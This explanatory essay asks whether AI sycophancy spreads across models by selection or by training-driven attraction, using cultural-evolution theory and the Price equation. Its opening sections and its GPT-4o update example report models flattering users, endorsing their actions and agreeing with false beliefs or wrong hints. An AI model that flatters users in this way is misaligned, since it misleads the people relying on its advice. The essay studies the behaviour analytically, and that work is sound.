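# Telling Selection from Attraction When a Trait Spreads Across AI Models

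## Selection and attraction as two explanations of a spreading trait

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often praise or agree with users when an honest adviser would object. Researchers call this sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models from seven developers and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

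Selection is one of two main explanations for how so many models came to share the habit. People like flattering models and use them more, so companies keep those models in service and developers choose them as the starting point for new ones, which inherit the flattery. Part of this explanation is well supported. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments don't show whether popular models also have more successors, which must be true for selection to explain the spread.

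The other explanation is attraction. Developers train each new model on much the same human writing and then on much the same kind of human ratings, and this training produces flattery afresh in each one, whether or not flattering models do better than blunt ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes a model towards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, under light training pressure, a model comes to agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has almost nothing to amplify.

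*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides some direct evidence by comparing published versions of four series of open models from before and after the later stages of training. None of the base models (models trained from scratch, from which others derive) agreed detectably more with a tentative user, who ends a sentence with "maybe?", than with a confident one, who ends it with "right?", but all four did after the later training. We would expect this pattern if training rebuilds the habit each time. However, the habit is narrower than flattery, and three of the four series come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they are hardly independent repetitions.

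It is less clear that human ratings rebuild the trait. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three collections of human judgements. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the difference was often largest where the user was right. Training can magnify a small difference. But the paper also found another source of pressure in AI judges that grade answers for qualities such as supportiveness, so human ratings alone probably don't explain attraction.

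An update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o involved both selection and attraction. In April 2025, engineers made many candidate versions of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users who tried a handful of them preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH despite the doubts of the team in charge of the chatbot's tone, then withdrew it within days amid complaints about its flattery. Choosing HH over the other versions because users liked it was a selection step, but attraction had already acted during the training that made HH flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had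 held flattery in check.

### The terms, with a worked example

A trait is any measurable feature of a model's behaviour or description, such as its rate of flattery or its licence. A variant is one form of the trait, such as heavy or minimal flattery, or a permissive or restrictive licence. The population is the set of models that an observer chooses to count. A descendant is a later model that receives weights, training data or instructions from an earlier one. The number of descendants a model has depends a good deal on which of these kinds of inheritance one counts. A lineage is a chain of models linked by descent. Fitness here means the number of descendants that a variant leaves, regardless of its quality.

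Selection is a change in a trait's frequency that occurs because carriers of some variants leave more descendants than carriers of others. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) list three conditions for selection: members of the population vary, descendants tend to resemble their parents, and the variants differ in fitness. Attraction is change that occurs because copies depart from their sources in a consistent direction. The trait value they tend to move towards is called an attractor. Claidière and colleagues define attraction broadly enough to include selection as a special case, but the question of how to tell the two apart arises only under the narrower definition given here.

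In an invented population of 100 models, 20 flatter heavily. If each flatterer leaves four descendants, every other model leaves one, and all descendants take after their parents, the next generation has 160 models, 80 of which flatter. Suppose instead that every model leaves one descendant. The flatterers' descendants all flatter, and so do 30 of the other 80, because of their training. The next generation then has 100 models, 50 of which flatter. In both cases flattery rises from 20% to 50%, and someone who only surveyed the models before and after could not tell which had happened. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which models descended from which. The Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology, can then split the change into a part due to unequal numbers of descendants and a part due to differences between parents and their descendants.

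RLHF counts as selection if the population is the set of answers that one model might give, since it makes high-reward answers more frequent and low-reward answers rarer. If the population is a set of models, the same training counts as attraction, because it moves each new model away from its source in a consistent direction.

A third possible explanation is drift, which is change by chance alone. For example, a company might pick one of several equally good base models more or less at random as the starting point for its next fifty models. If that base model happens to overuse some metaphor, the fifty new models may overuse it too, although nobody wanted the metaphor and nothing in the later training favours it. Chance matters most when numbers are small, and there are far fewer base models than models built on them. Every test for selection or attraction therefore has to show first that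 chance would not have produced the same result.

### Cinderella and the baby's name

The idea of attraction comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. Richard Dawkins and others had described culture as made up of units that replicate with occasional errors and spread by selection. Dawkins named these units memes. Sperber (1996), in *Author’s presentation of Explaining Culture*, objects that people generally transform an idea when they pass it on, and that exact replication is only the limiting case in which nothing changes. On his account, traditions stay stable because the transformations tend towards particular forms, or attractors. Close to an attractor, the changes are small and tend to cancel out, so the result looks like copying. This explains much of the difficulty with AI models, since a trait that training reliably rebuilds in every generation can look from outside exactly like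 one that was handed down.

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, illustrate attraction with Cinderella and selection with baby names. Hardly anyone retells Cinderella word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother appear in telling after telling, perhaps because they are so memorable that each narrator puts them back. Parents naming a baby mostly choose an existing name and leave it unchanged, and a name becomes common because more parents pick it. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat the two examples as ends of a continuum, and where any real tradition falls on it as an empirical question.

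They knew of only one experiment that directly compared the two processes, Eriksson and Coultas's study of disgusting stories. When people retold stories from memory along a chain, the disgusting details survived better than the mild ones. When people could only choose which stories to read and pass on, without altering them, the disgusting ones again survived better, and the mild material disappeared, whereas some of it had remained in the retellings. The same human taste therefore operated through both processes. Flattery may well work the same way, because a liking for agreement can affect both the ratings that shape a model and people's choice of which model to use.

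In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) simulated both processes. They scattered 100 items over a square, with each item's position representing its trait, and in each round replaced them with 100 new items, each produced from one of the old. To simulate selection, they drew two old items at random, used the one nearer the centre as the source, and added a random copying error. To simulate attraction, they drew one source at random and shifted the new item by a step that tended to point towards the centre. In both cases the population gathered around the centre and stayed there. With a random source and random error, which amounts to drift, the average position barely moved from one round to the next but wandered over the long run, even when the errors were tiny. The fact that a trait settles and lasts therefore doesn't show that it was selected,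 or even copied accurately.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game (2024)* applies the idea to AI with chains of language models, where each model receives the text the previous one produced. If an attractor exists, texts that start out different should end up alike. The text evolves in these chains, but when a trait spreads across models, the models are the population and pass traits on by other means.

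### Four ways a trait passes between models

Models inherit traits most literally through weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. In fine-tuning, a developer copies the weights of an existing model and trains them further. The copy starts out identical to its source and keeps any trait that fine-tuning does not alter. But fine-tuning can also change many copies in the same direction, so attraction can operate even where copying is most exact. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and finds that fine-tuned models list far fewer languages than their parents and drift overwhelmingly towards English.

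In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another without copying its weights. The new model has to reconstruct the trait from examples of the older model's behaviour, and it will presumably reproduce a habit more closely if the habit appears in every second answer than if it appears in every thousandth. Model outputs also enter training through ordinary fine-tuning, which OpenAI describes as using sample responses from people or existing models. Distillation falls between the examples of the name and the fairy tale, because the new model reconstructs the trait but follows a pattern supplied by the older one.

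Training data can make models alike in two ways that are easily confused. In the first, two developers may use the same human text, or ratings from similar people, and both end up with a flattering model. Each training run builds the trait from a common source, and nothing passes between the models. In the second, text written by an older model ends up in the training data of a later one, which makes the later model a descendant. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) follows this process over ten generations, with two models and three languages, and compares it to the way human languages change as each generation learns from the last. It cites an earlier proof that a model's biases grow from one generation to the next under such retraining. Here too, training rebuilds the trait, which may end up stronger than it was in the older model.

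Traits can also spread through reused instructions, chiefly the system prompt, a text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The wording is copied exactly, but each model has to produce the behaviour anew, so two models may respond to the same line quite differently. Traits that depend on instructions can also be changed quickly. When OpenAI wanted to curb the flattery of its April update, it altered the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the older model on Monday.

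### What depends on the answer

The right remedy for flattery depends on how it spreads. If it spreads by selection, it should become less common if companies stop keeping models in service because users enjoy the praise, and developers stop choosing such models to build on. Flattering models would then lose their advantage in producing descendants, and blunter lineages could overtake them. These changes should not be enough if flattery spreads by attraction. Even if developers withdrew every flattering model, training would produce the habit again in the next ones until someone changed the data, ratings or rewards used.

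That prediction needs careful testing, because user ratings can decide which model a company keeps and can also serve as a training signal for the next one, as they did at OpenAI. When they do both, a reform that altered the ratings would act on selection and attraction together, and we could not tell from a later fall in flattery which of the two had been responsible.

Six kinds of evidence could help distinguish selection from attraction. Counts of descendants can show whether developers copy and build on models with the trait more than on models without it. Starting frequency matters because selection can only favour variants that already exist, whereas attraction can produce a trait that no model yet has. The curve of spread may also differ, since the two processes may be fastest at different stages. An inherited trait should persist within lines of descent, while a rebuilt one should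 also appear in models whose ancestors lacked it. Similarity between model families that developers built separately suggests attraction, provided no data has passed between them. Finally, a change in deployment incentives, meaning whatever makes a model more likely to gain users and successors, directly tests the prediction about remedies.

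## Splitting trait change into a selection part and a transformation part

The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection part and a transformation part. In *Selection and Covariance*, George Price (1970) presented the mathematics as a treatment of selection in general, with genetics as one application. His example from outside genetics was students taking a course. If brighter students are more likely to pass, and nobody's IQ changes during the course, those who pass will have a higher average IQ than those who enrolled, through selection alone.

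### The equation and its derivation

Suppose an observer has a list of parent models and all their descendants in the next generation. For each parent, z is the value of the trait, w is the number of descendants, and Δz is the average trait value of its descendants minus its own. A bar marks an average over all the parents, so z̄ is their average trait value and w̄ their average number of descendants. Δz̄ is the change in the average, meaning the descendants' average minus the parents' average. The equation is:

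Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

E also stands for an average over the parents, so E(w Δz) is the average of w multiplied by Δz. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which equals E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the selection term. E(w Δz)/w̄ is the transformation term, which much of the literature calls the transmission term. The transformation term gives more weight to parents with more descendants, because a change in forty copies moves the average further than the same change in one.

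The derivation takes a few lines. A parent with trait value z leaves w descendants whose average value is z + Δz. Adding these up over all parents and dividing by the total number of descendants gives the descendants' average:

E(wz)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Subtracting the parents' average, z̄, which is the same as w̄z̄/w̄, gives the change:

Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The expression in square brackets is the covariance. The derivation doesn't depend on how the trait passes from parent to descendant. As Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, the equation would hold even if someone matched descendants to parents arbitrarily.

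### A worked example

Suppose a model's wordiness is the share of its answers that run past 300 words. Three models have wordiness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.40. They leave 1, 1 and 4 descendants respectively, and each descendant's wordiness is 0.05 higher than its parent's. One descendant therefore scores 0.25, one scores 0.45 and four score 0.65, an average of 0.55.

The average number of descendants, w̄, is 2. Multiplying each parent's wordiness by its number of descendants gives 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4, with an average of 1.0. Subtracting w̄z̄, which is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, leaves a covariance of 0.20, and dividing by w̄ gives a selection term of 0.10. The products of w and Δz are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, with an average of 0.10, and dividing by w̄ gives a transformation term of 0.05. The two terms add up to the full rise of 0.15.

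Now suppose that each model leaves two descendants and each copy is 0.15 wordier than its parent. The average again rises to 0.55, but without selection. It would also reach 0.55 if the least wordy model left the most descendants, provided that each copy added enough wordiness to offset that selection.

| Descendants of the models at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 | Wordiness added per copy | Selection term | Transformation term | New average |
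|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | 0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.55 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.25 | −0.10 | +0.25 | 0.55 |

As in the earlier example of flattery, we can't identify the cause from the total change, or even from the full set of scores. The six descendants in the top row have scores of 0.25, 0.45 and four times 0.65. Suppose the parent at 0.2 produced the two lowest scorers, and each of the other parents produced two of those at 0.65. Only the links between parents and descendants have changed, but every parent now has two descendants, so the selection term is zero and transformation accounts for the whole 0.15.

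### From genes to songs

Geneticists can often ignore the transformation term. Cells copy DNA faithfully, and mutations are random with respect to their usefulness, so changes in transmission usually average out to about zero (Nettle, 2020, *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*). If a useful feature spreads steadily through a species, selection is therefore the obvious explanation. The same inference is unsafe for culture, because people change stories and songs in consistent directions as they pass them on.

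El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle set out a general way to apply the Price equation to culture in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (2014). Fitness here means influence on what other people later do, and need not involve having children. Nettle illustrates the approach with songs that become simpler over time. The trait is a song's entropy, roughly how hard it is to predict the next note, and a singer's fitness is the number of later singers who learn from them.

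Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the generation before. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and on average reproduced what they heard. In a second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but simplified those songs so much that average complexity still fell. The curves of average complexity look almost identical in all three versions. The third version matches the bottom row of the table, where selection favors the opposite of the overall change in the trait.

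The equation requires three kinds of data: links from parents to descendants, trait values for both, and a count of each parent's descendants. The selection term depends only on the parents' trait values and the counts, so an observer can calculate it without testing any descendants. The transformation term also depends on the descendants' trait values. An observer who knows the total change could instead subtract the selection term from it, but the result would include the effects of any missing links and faulty measurements.

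Experimenters can avoid much of this work by fixing one of the terms in advance. In a chain of retellings, every version has exactly one descendant, so the covariance is zero whatever the trait, and any consistent change must be transformation. The chains of language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* have the same property. Nettle contrasts such chains with an experiment by MacCallum and colleagues in which the public chose among computer-generated tunes. That design allowed selection but no bias in transmission. Features that recur in human music emerged under both designs.

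Nettle takes the large effects in chain experiments as a sign that transformation may account for most cultural change. The experiments show that large changes can happen without selection. But because they exclude selection by design, they can't show how strong it is elsewhere.

### The equation applied to a training run

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the equation to reinforcement learning, treating the answers a model might give as the population. The fitness of an answer is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The transformation term is zero for any trait that an observer can judge from the answer alone, such as sycophancy, because the same words are equally sycophantic whichever version of the model produces them.

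The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user passed on a suggested answer as a hint. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then tested whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer. When the training hints were right at least half the time, five of the nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no hints, the effect of changing the hint ended near zero. Averaged over the runs in each condition, the sum of the selection terms over training was within 0.016 of the measured change.

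That match shows that the researchers could estimate the selection term accurately from samples. It doesn't test the equation itself, which is true by algebra. As with RLHF, the change would count as transformation if the population consisted of whole models, as it does in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Limits of the split

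The selection term can be positive even if the trait didn't help its carriers. The wordiest model in the example may have left four descendants because it had a permissive licence or came from a famous developer. Soubki and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers, and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones. They call this hitchhiking. It still counts as selection because carriers leave more descendants, but adding the trait to an answer would not increase its reward.

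Philosophers disagree about when the terms describe causes. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the terms do so only if one adds an explicit model of what causes what. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that their account sets aside hidden common causes for simplicity. For AI models that would be a serious omission, because a developer's size and reputation could easily affect both how its models behave and how many people build on them.

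Chance can also produce a selection term. If the developers of the six descendants had each picked one of the three parents at random, the term would have been 0.10 or higher about 11% of the time. With so few parents, a covariance of this size is weak evidence that anyone preferred wordy models or a trait correlated with wordiness.

The transformation term is harder to interpret because it contains everything that the selection term leaves out. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, warns that it equals transformation alone only when selection is very weak and frequency-independent, meaning that a variant's success does not depend on how common it is. Otherwise it also includes other factors, such as changes in the environment. Mesoudi credits this point to F. J. Weissing and supports it by applying the equation to fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with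 itself is its variance, which is never negative, so selection alone could never lower average fitness. When average fitness falls, as it sometimes does in nature, the transformation term must therefore be negative.

In the worked example, the parents' fitnesses were 1, 1 and 4, with a variance of 2 and hence a selection term of 1. If descendants inherited their parents' success, average fitness would rise from 2 to 3. But suppose developers build only twelve models from the six descendants, so that the average stays at 2. The transformation term must then be −1, even if every copy was perfect, because the popular model's descendants had to compete with one another.

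Wordiness doesn't depend on competition in this direct way, but it can depend on the environment. If users start asking harder questions, the same model will write longer answers. Parents and descendants should therefore answer the same questions, and the same grader should score them, or a change in the test will look like a change in the models. Selection that the observer misses can also be counted as transformation. For example, someone who counted only OpenAI's released models would miss its choice of HH over the other versions of the GPT-4o update. They would see one parent with one flattering descendant and attribute the whole difference to transformation.

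The equation also has no place for a descendant without a parent. This matters for AI because developers also train base models from scratch. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a separate term for newcomers. If newcomers make up a share p of the new generation, the ordinary Price terms are multiplied by 1 − p, and the new term is p times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old population's. Adding two unrelated models with wordiness 0.70 to the six descendants would raise the new average to about 0.59. Of the total rise of 0.1875, selection would account for 0.075, transformation for 0.0375 and the newcomers for 0.075. If models trained from scratch keep developing the same habit, much of the evidence may lie in the newcomer term, and an observer who studied only family trees would miss it.

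Even with perfect data, there is more than one exact way to split the change. Frank gives an alternative, Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz), where z′ is the average trait value of a parent's descendants. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers it because its transformation term does not include fitness, while Frank sees uses for both. The two versions give the same results when every copy changes by the same amount. But if only the popular model's descendants become wordier, by 0.075 each, the usual version gives 0.10 for selection and 0.05 for transformation, while the alternative gives 0.125 and 0.025.

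The equation also can't be used to forecast the next generation, because it contains no information about which of the new models will leave descendants. Critics such as Martin Nowak dismiss it as a tautology. Frank, who had called it that himself years earlier, replies that much of mathematics consists of rewriting one thing as another, and that some of the rewritings are useful. For a spreading trait, the Price equation is useful mainly because it specifies what to measure.

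### Guided variation

Guided variation, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described in 1985, is the standard example of directional change without selection. As Acerbi and Mesoudi explain, individuals modify a trait in a consistent direction, through trial and error or reasoning, and then pass on the modified version. Learners choose whom to copy without regard to the trait. If everyone modifies it in the same direction, the population soon converges on the value they favour.

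In a simple version, each new model starts as a copy of an old one, and training then closes a quarter of the gap between its wordiness and 0.80. If every model begins at 0.40, the next generation is at 0.50 and the one after that at 0.575. Selection contributes nothing, even if some models have more descendants than others, because the parents in each generation are equally wordy and so the covariance is zero.

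Boyd and Richerson contrasted guided variation with what they later called content bias, in which people compare the available variants and adopt the one they prefer without changing it. Content bias is a form of selection, so it has no effect when everyone already has the same variant. Guided variation can still change the trait in that case, as in the example above, where every model began at 0.40.

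Guided variation requires learners to improve the trait by some standard, so not all consistent transformation qualifies. Nettle's forgetful singers, for example, simplified their songs without trying to improve them. Flattery that increases during training because raters reward it is a better fit for guided variation, although it is an improvement only by the raters' standard.

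## Whether attraction and selection are rivals

In the Price equation, selection and transformation are two terms in one sum, so both can act on the same trait. But researchers who study culture have argued since the 1990s over whether attraction competes with selection, includes it or works alongside it. They disagree partly about how to use the word "attraction" and partly about what happens when people learn from one another.

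### Selection as a kind of attraction

Claidière and colleagues treat culture as a population of items, such as versions of a folk tale, in which the frequency of each type can change over time. They sort models of such populations into three nested classes: evolutionary, selectional and replicative. In an evolutionary model, the mix of types at one time depends on the earlier mix, whatever the mechanism. A selectional model adds inheritance and differences in fitness. A replicative model also requires that descendants resemble their parents because they are copied, as DNA is. If training makes every new model wordier than its parent, and wordiness doesn't affect how many descendants a model has, the change is evolutionary but not selectional. Claidière and colleagues class attraction as evolutionary and hold that it is selectional only in certain circumstances.

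*Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) uses the extended definition of attraction, "the probabilistic favoring of some types of items over others". This covers both a story that narrators keep altering in the same way and a name that parents keep choosing. An attractor is a type that becomes common and stable as a result. The paper compares it to a centre of gravity or a life expectancy, which summarises many cases but causes nothing. Calling flattery an attractor therefore means only that models cluster there. An explanation must also name the factors that push them there, such as a reward based on users' thumbs-up, and offer evidence for those factors besides the clustering itself.

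The definition is so wide because its supporters think the same processes produce both stability and change. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, imagines a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than the original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page eventually turns black, and from then on the machine reproduces it perfectly. A visitor who arrived then would think the photocopier worked, and would have to copy a white page to discover the fault.

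Morin finds something similar in medieval manuscripts. Many of the scribes' errors began as attempts to correct the text using their knowledge of spelling and meaning. The same knowledge could also help them restore the true reading.

### Two ends of a continuum

Acerbi and Mesoudi object that attraction in the extended sense means little more than "cultural evolution". Standard models of cultural evolution have included both selection and transformation since the 1980s, so they see no need for a second name. They use "attraction" only for transformation, the narrow definition, and ask how much selection and transformation each contribute in a given domain.

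Tying a Windsor knot requires faithful copying. Someone who gets nine of the ten steps right ends up with a shapeless tangle that doesn't show how to fix it. Copying is looser when people reproduce a message by hand. Acerbi and Mesoudi cite a study by Adamic and colleagues, which found a mutation rate of 11% in Facebook posts that asked readers to copy and paste the text themselves. Some of the changes had a clear direction. Among conservatives, a post saying that nobody should die for lack of health insurance became one saying that nobody should die because the government is involved in health care.

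The answer also depends on what counts as the trait. In an experiment by Mesoudi and colleagues, people passed a mixture of stories along a chain. The stories about social life survived largely intact, while the others almost disappeared. If the trait is the set of stories each person holds, it changed in a consistent direction as it passed from person to person, which is transformation. If each story is a separate trait, some survived with little alteration and others disappeared, which is selection. RLHF can also be described either way, depending on what counts as the trait.

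The two processes can also act at different levels of the same tradition. Acerbi and Mesoudi suggest that attraction explains why undead beings are popular in general, and that selection explains why Dracula is more popular than the rest. Similarly, training might make models prone to overusing some metaphor, while developers' choice of a base model determines which one.

Morin's research on European Renaissance portraits found that sitters increasingly looked straight at the viewer, perhaps because people find a direct gaze more striking. Individual painters didn't change their habits over their careers, so the shift came from each new generation. Younger painters may have copied the most successful portraits, which happened to have a direct gaze, or they may have copied their teachers' style and turned the eyes towards the viewer. Morin accepts that the split between selection and transformation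 may differ depending on whether one counts portraits or painters. The split still isn't arbitrary, because each term has a definite value once the unit is fixed. But one can't directly compare the results of a study that counts models with those of a study that counts answers.

Acerbi and Mesoudi also regard narrow attraction as identical to guided variation. Morin disagrees, because guided variation assumes that people either learn for themselves or copy others, and the scribes did both at once. Acerbi has since moved closer to Morin's view, and the simulation study by Acerbi and colleagues treats narrow attraction and guided variation as different.

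### Adaptation without selection

In biology, selection explains why organisms fit their surroundings so well. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that every such gain in fit, including every gain in knowledge, comes from blind variation followed by selective retention. If boat builders avoid hopeless designs because they know what floats, Campbell would trace that knowledge to earlier blind trial and error. On this view, attraction can't replace selection as an explanation of useful traits, because selection must have produced whatever steers the attraction.

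In *Cultural selection*, Lewens sets aside Campbell's general thesis and argues that selection among cultural items isn't needed to explain cultural adaptation. His first example is Darwin's account of morality. Darwin used natural selection to explain why people care for their children and their tribe. He attributed the later improvement in moral rules to language, experience and reasoning, which led people to extend their sympathy to strangers. This improvement was gradual and each step built on the last, but Darwin didn't describe it as selection.

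Lewens also wants to keep selection. Evolutionary developmental biology explains adaptation partly by selection and partly by the way organisms are built, which makes some variations easier to produce than others. Lewens proposes the same combination for culture. For example, selection might spread a moderately good gadget to many workshops, where more people can then improve it intelligently. Open AI models may well follow this pattern, with a popular model attracting more developers, any of whom may find a way to improve it.

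The book's main test case is manioc, a poisonous tuber that the Tukanoan people of Amazonia make into bread, waiting two days before they cook it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that people often follow such techniques without knowing why they work, and that selective copying over generations refined them. Lewens replies that blind copying can't explain how the technique began. He also gives weight to people's judgement and to a general taste for fermented food, which presumably inclined cooks to let the mixture stand.

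Campbell and Lewens disagree less than they seem to, because Campbell's thesis leaves open where selection happens. It could take place among ideas in an inventor's head, before anyone else sees the result. In RLHF, selection likewise happens inside a training run, so flattery could spread among models by attraction alone even if Campbell was right.

### Which force decides the outcome

Sperber had argued that strong attractors would swamp the weaker effects of selection. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, assumed strong attractors for the sake of argument and reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, each person has a belief about the moon, scored from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means believing the moon is a conscious being with moods and goals, and a score of 1 means believing it is a big rock that obeys physical laws. Mixed beliefs are harder to hold, so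 0 and 1 are attractors. A learner who copies someone below a certain boundary ends up closer to 0 than that person, and a learner who copies someone above it ends up closer to 1. The model also includes selection, because people with higher scores are more likely to be copied.

Henrich and Boyd simulated 200 people, with the boundary at 0.6 and the starting scores spread evenly. Each learner closed half of the remaining distance to the attractor, and someone at 1 was 5% more likely to be copied than someone at 0. With these values attraction does its work quickly: after five rounds, every score is within 0.02 of either 0 or 1. After that, almost the only thing that can change is p, the share of people near 1. It follows the standard equation for selection between two discrete types:

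Δp ≈ 0.05p(1 − p)/(1 + 0.05p)

The right-hand side is positive whenever both beliefs are present, so p keeps rising until everyone thinks the moon is a rock. Starting from 40%, this takes about 100 rounds to reach 99%. Chance can interfere in a small population, and if selection is very weak, chance may even carry everyone to 0. Otherwise selection decides the outcome, and stronger attractors only make the equation more accurate.

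Henrich and Boyd's result depends on the assumption that no learner ever crosses the boundary. Once attraction has sorted people into two camps, selection is the only systematic influence on the size of the camps. The result also requires at least two attractors. If there were only one, everyone would end up there, leaving no variation for selection to act on. So the result doesn't apply if training drives every AI model towards flattery, whatever the model was like before.

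Claidière and Sperber (2007) replied in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* that attraction is only a tendency, and that attraction and selection both affect the outcome. They used the narrow definition of attraction, a choice that Scott-Phillips and colleagues explain as a way of engaging with Henrich and Boyd on their own terms.

Acerbi and Mesoudi identify two assumptions that Claidière and Sperber changed in their reply to Henrich and Boyd. One is that selection favours one of the attractors. If a society instead most admires people with a mixed theory of the moon, somewhere between the attractors, the population converges on whichever attractor lies on the same side of the boundary as the admired theory, never on the admired theory itself. Selection therefore determines the side on which the population ends up, while its final value there depends on attraction. In Claidière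 and Sperber's own example, a newcomer copies a light smoker but then tends to move towards either no cigarettes or 25 a day.

The second change is to let some learners cross the boundary. An attractor can then keep pulling back people whom selection has moved away from it, so the final mix depends on the relative strength of the two forces. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a weak attractor pulls learners in more slowly, but none of them escape it.

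Henrich and Boyd's paper also contains a model in which selection can lose. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, but a typical copy falls short by an amount α, with a random scatter of size β. In a group of N learners, average skill changes in each round by:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss through poor copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners, one of whom may surpass the original by luck and become the next person to copy. If α is three times β, skill improves in any group of 12 or more, but if α is seven times β, the group must have at least 616. Henrich has used this model to explain why Tasmanians lost complex technology over the past 8,000 years, after a sudden fall in population. Selection overrides transformation in the moon model because nothing else there moves people between the camps, so the paper does not support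 a general rule that selection overrides transformation.

### A trait that settles at 20%

In a simpler mathematical model, copies can gain a trait but not lose it. Suppose that developers dislike a certain verbal habit, so models that have it leave fewer descendants. Models with the habit have a fitness of 1 − s, and models without it have a fitness of 1. Training nevertheless introduces the habit, with probability m, into each copy that would otherwise lack it.

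Let p be the share of models with the habit and q = 1 − p the share without it. The average number of descendants is q + p(1 − s), which equals 1 − sp. A fraction 1 − m of the copies made from models without the habit stay free of it. In the next generation, the share without it is therefore:

q′ = q(1 − m)/(1 − sp)

This share stays the same when 1 − m = 1 − sp, which means that:

p = m/s

If p is below m/s, then q′ is smaller than q and the habit spreads. If p is above m/s, the habit declines. The population therefore returns to m/s after a disturbance if m is smaller than s. If m is at least s, selection can't remove the habit as fast as training introduces it, and eventually every model has it.

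With m = 0.02 and s = 0.1, the share of models with the habit settles at 20%. In a population of 1,000 models, the 200 with the habit leave 180 descendants and the other 800 leave 800. Training gives the habit to 16 of those 800, so 196 of the 980 new models have it, which is again 20%.

Selection alone would eliminate the habit, and attraction alone would spread it to every model. The 20% comes from the ratio of m to s, so m = 0.04 and s = 0.2 would give the same result. Someone who knew only that the habit was stable at 20% could not work out either value. Both processes continue while the habit is stable, but their effects cancel. In every generation, the selection term of the Price equation is about −1.6 percentage points and the transformation term is about +1.6.

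Biologists call this result mutation–selection balance. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* gives the general form for culture, with any number of types and a separate probability of changing from each type to each other type during learning. The two-type version assumes a large population and constant values of m and s, and AI models may not meet either condition for long. Reaching the balance also takes time, because near 20% the remaining gap takes about eight generations to halve, and many model families have not existed for that many generations.

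### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

The extended definition counts both s and m as attraction, with s acting through which models developers copy and m through what happens to the copies. The narrow definition counts only m. The habit settles at 20% under either definition, so they differ only in what they call attraction. The narrow one is more useful for studying a spreading trait because it gives different names to two quantities that need different measurements. Buskell makes a related complaint about the wider theory in *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*. He thinks it has a general framework and some good case studies but few tools for producing hypotheses at a level between the two.

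The sizes of s and m are matters of fact, as are the number of attractors, how often copies move between them, and whether selection favours the same variants as attraction. Supporters of the extended definition don't deny this. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, say that the two approaches make distinct predictions about transmission and spread, and that researchers can therefore distinguish the roles of selection and attraction in particular cases.

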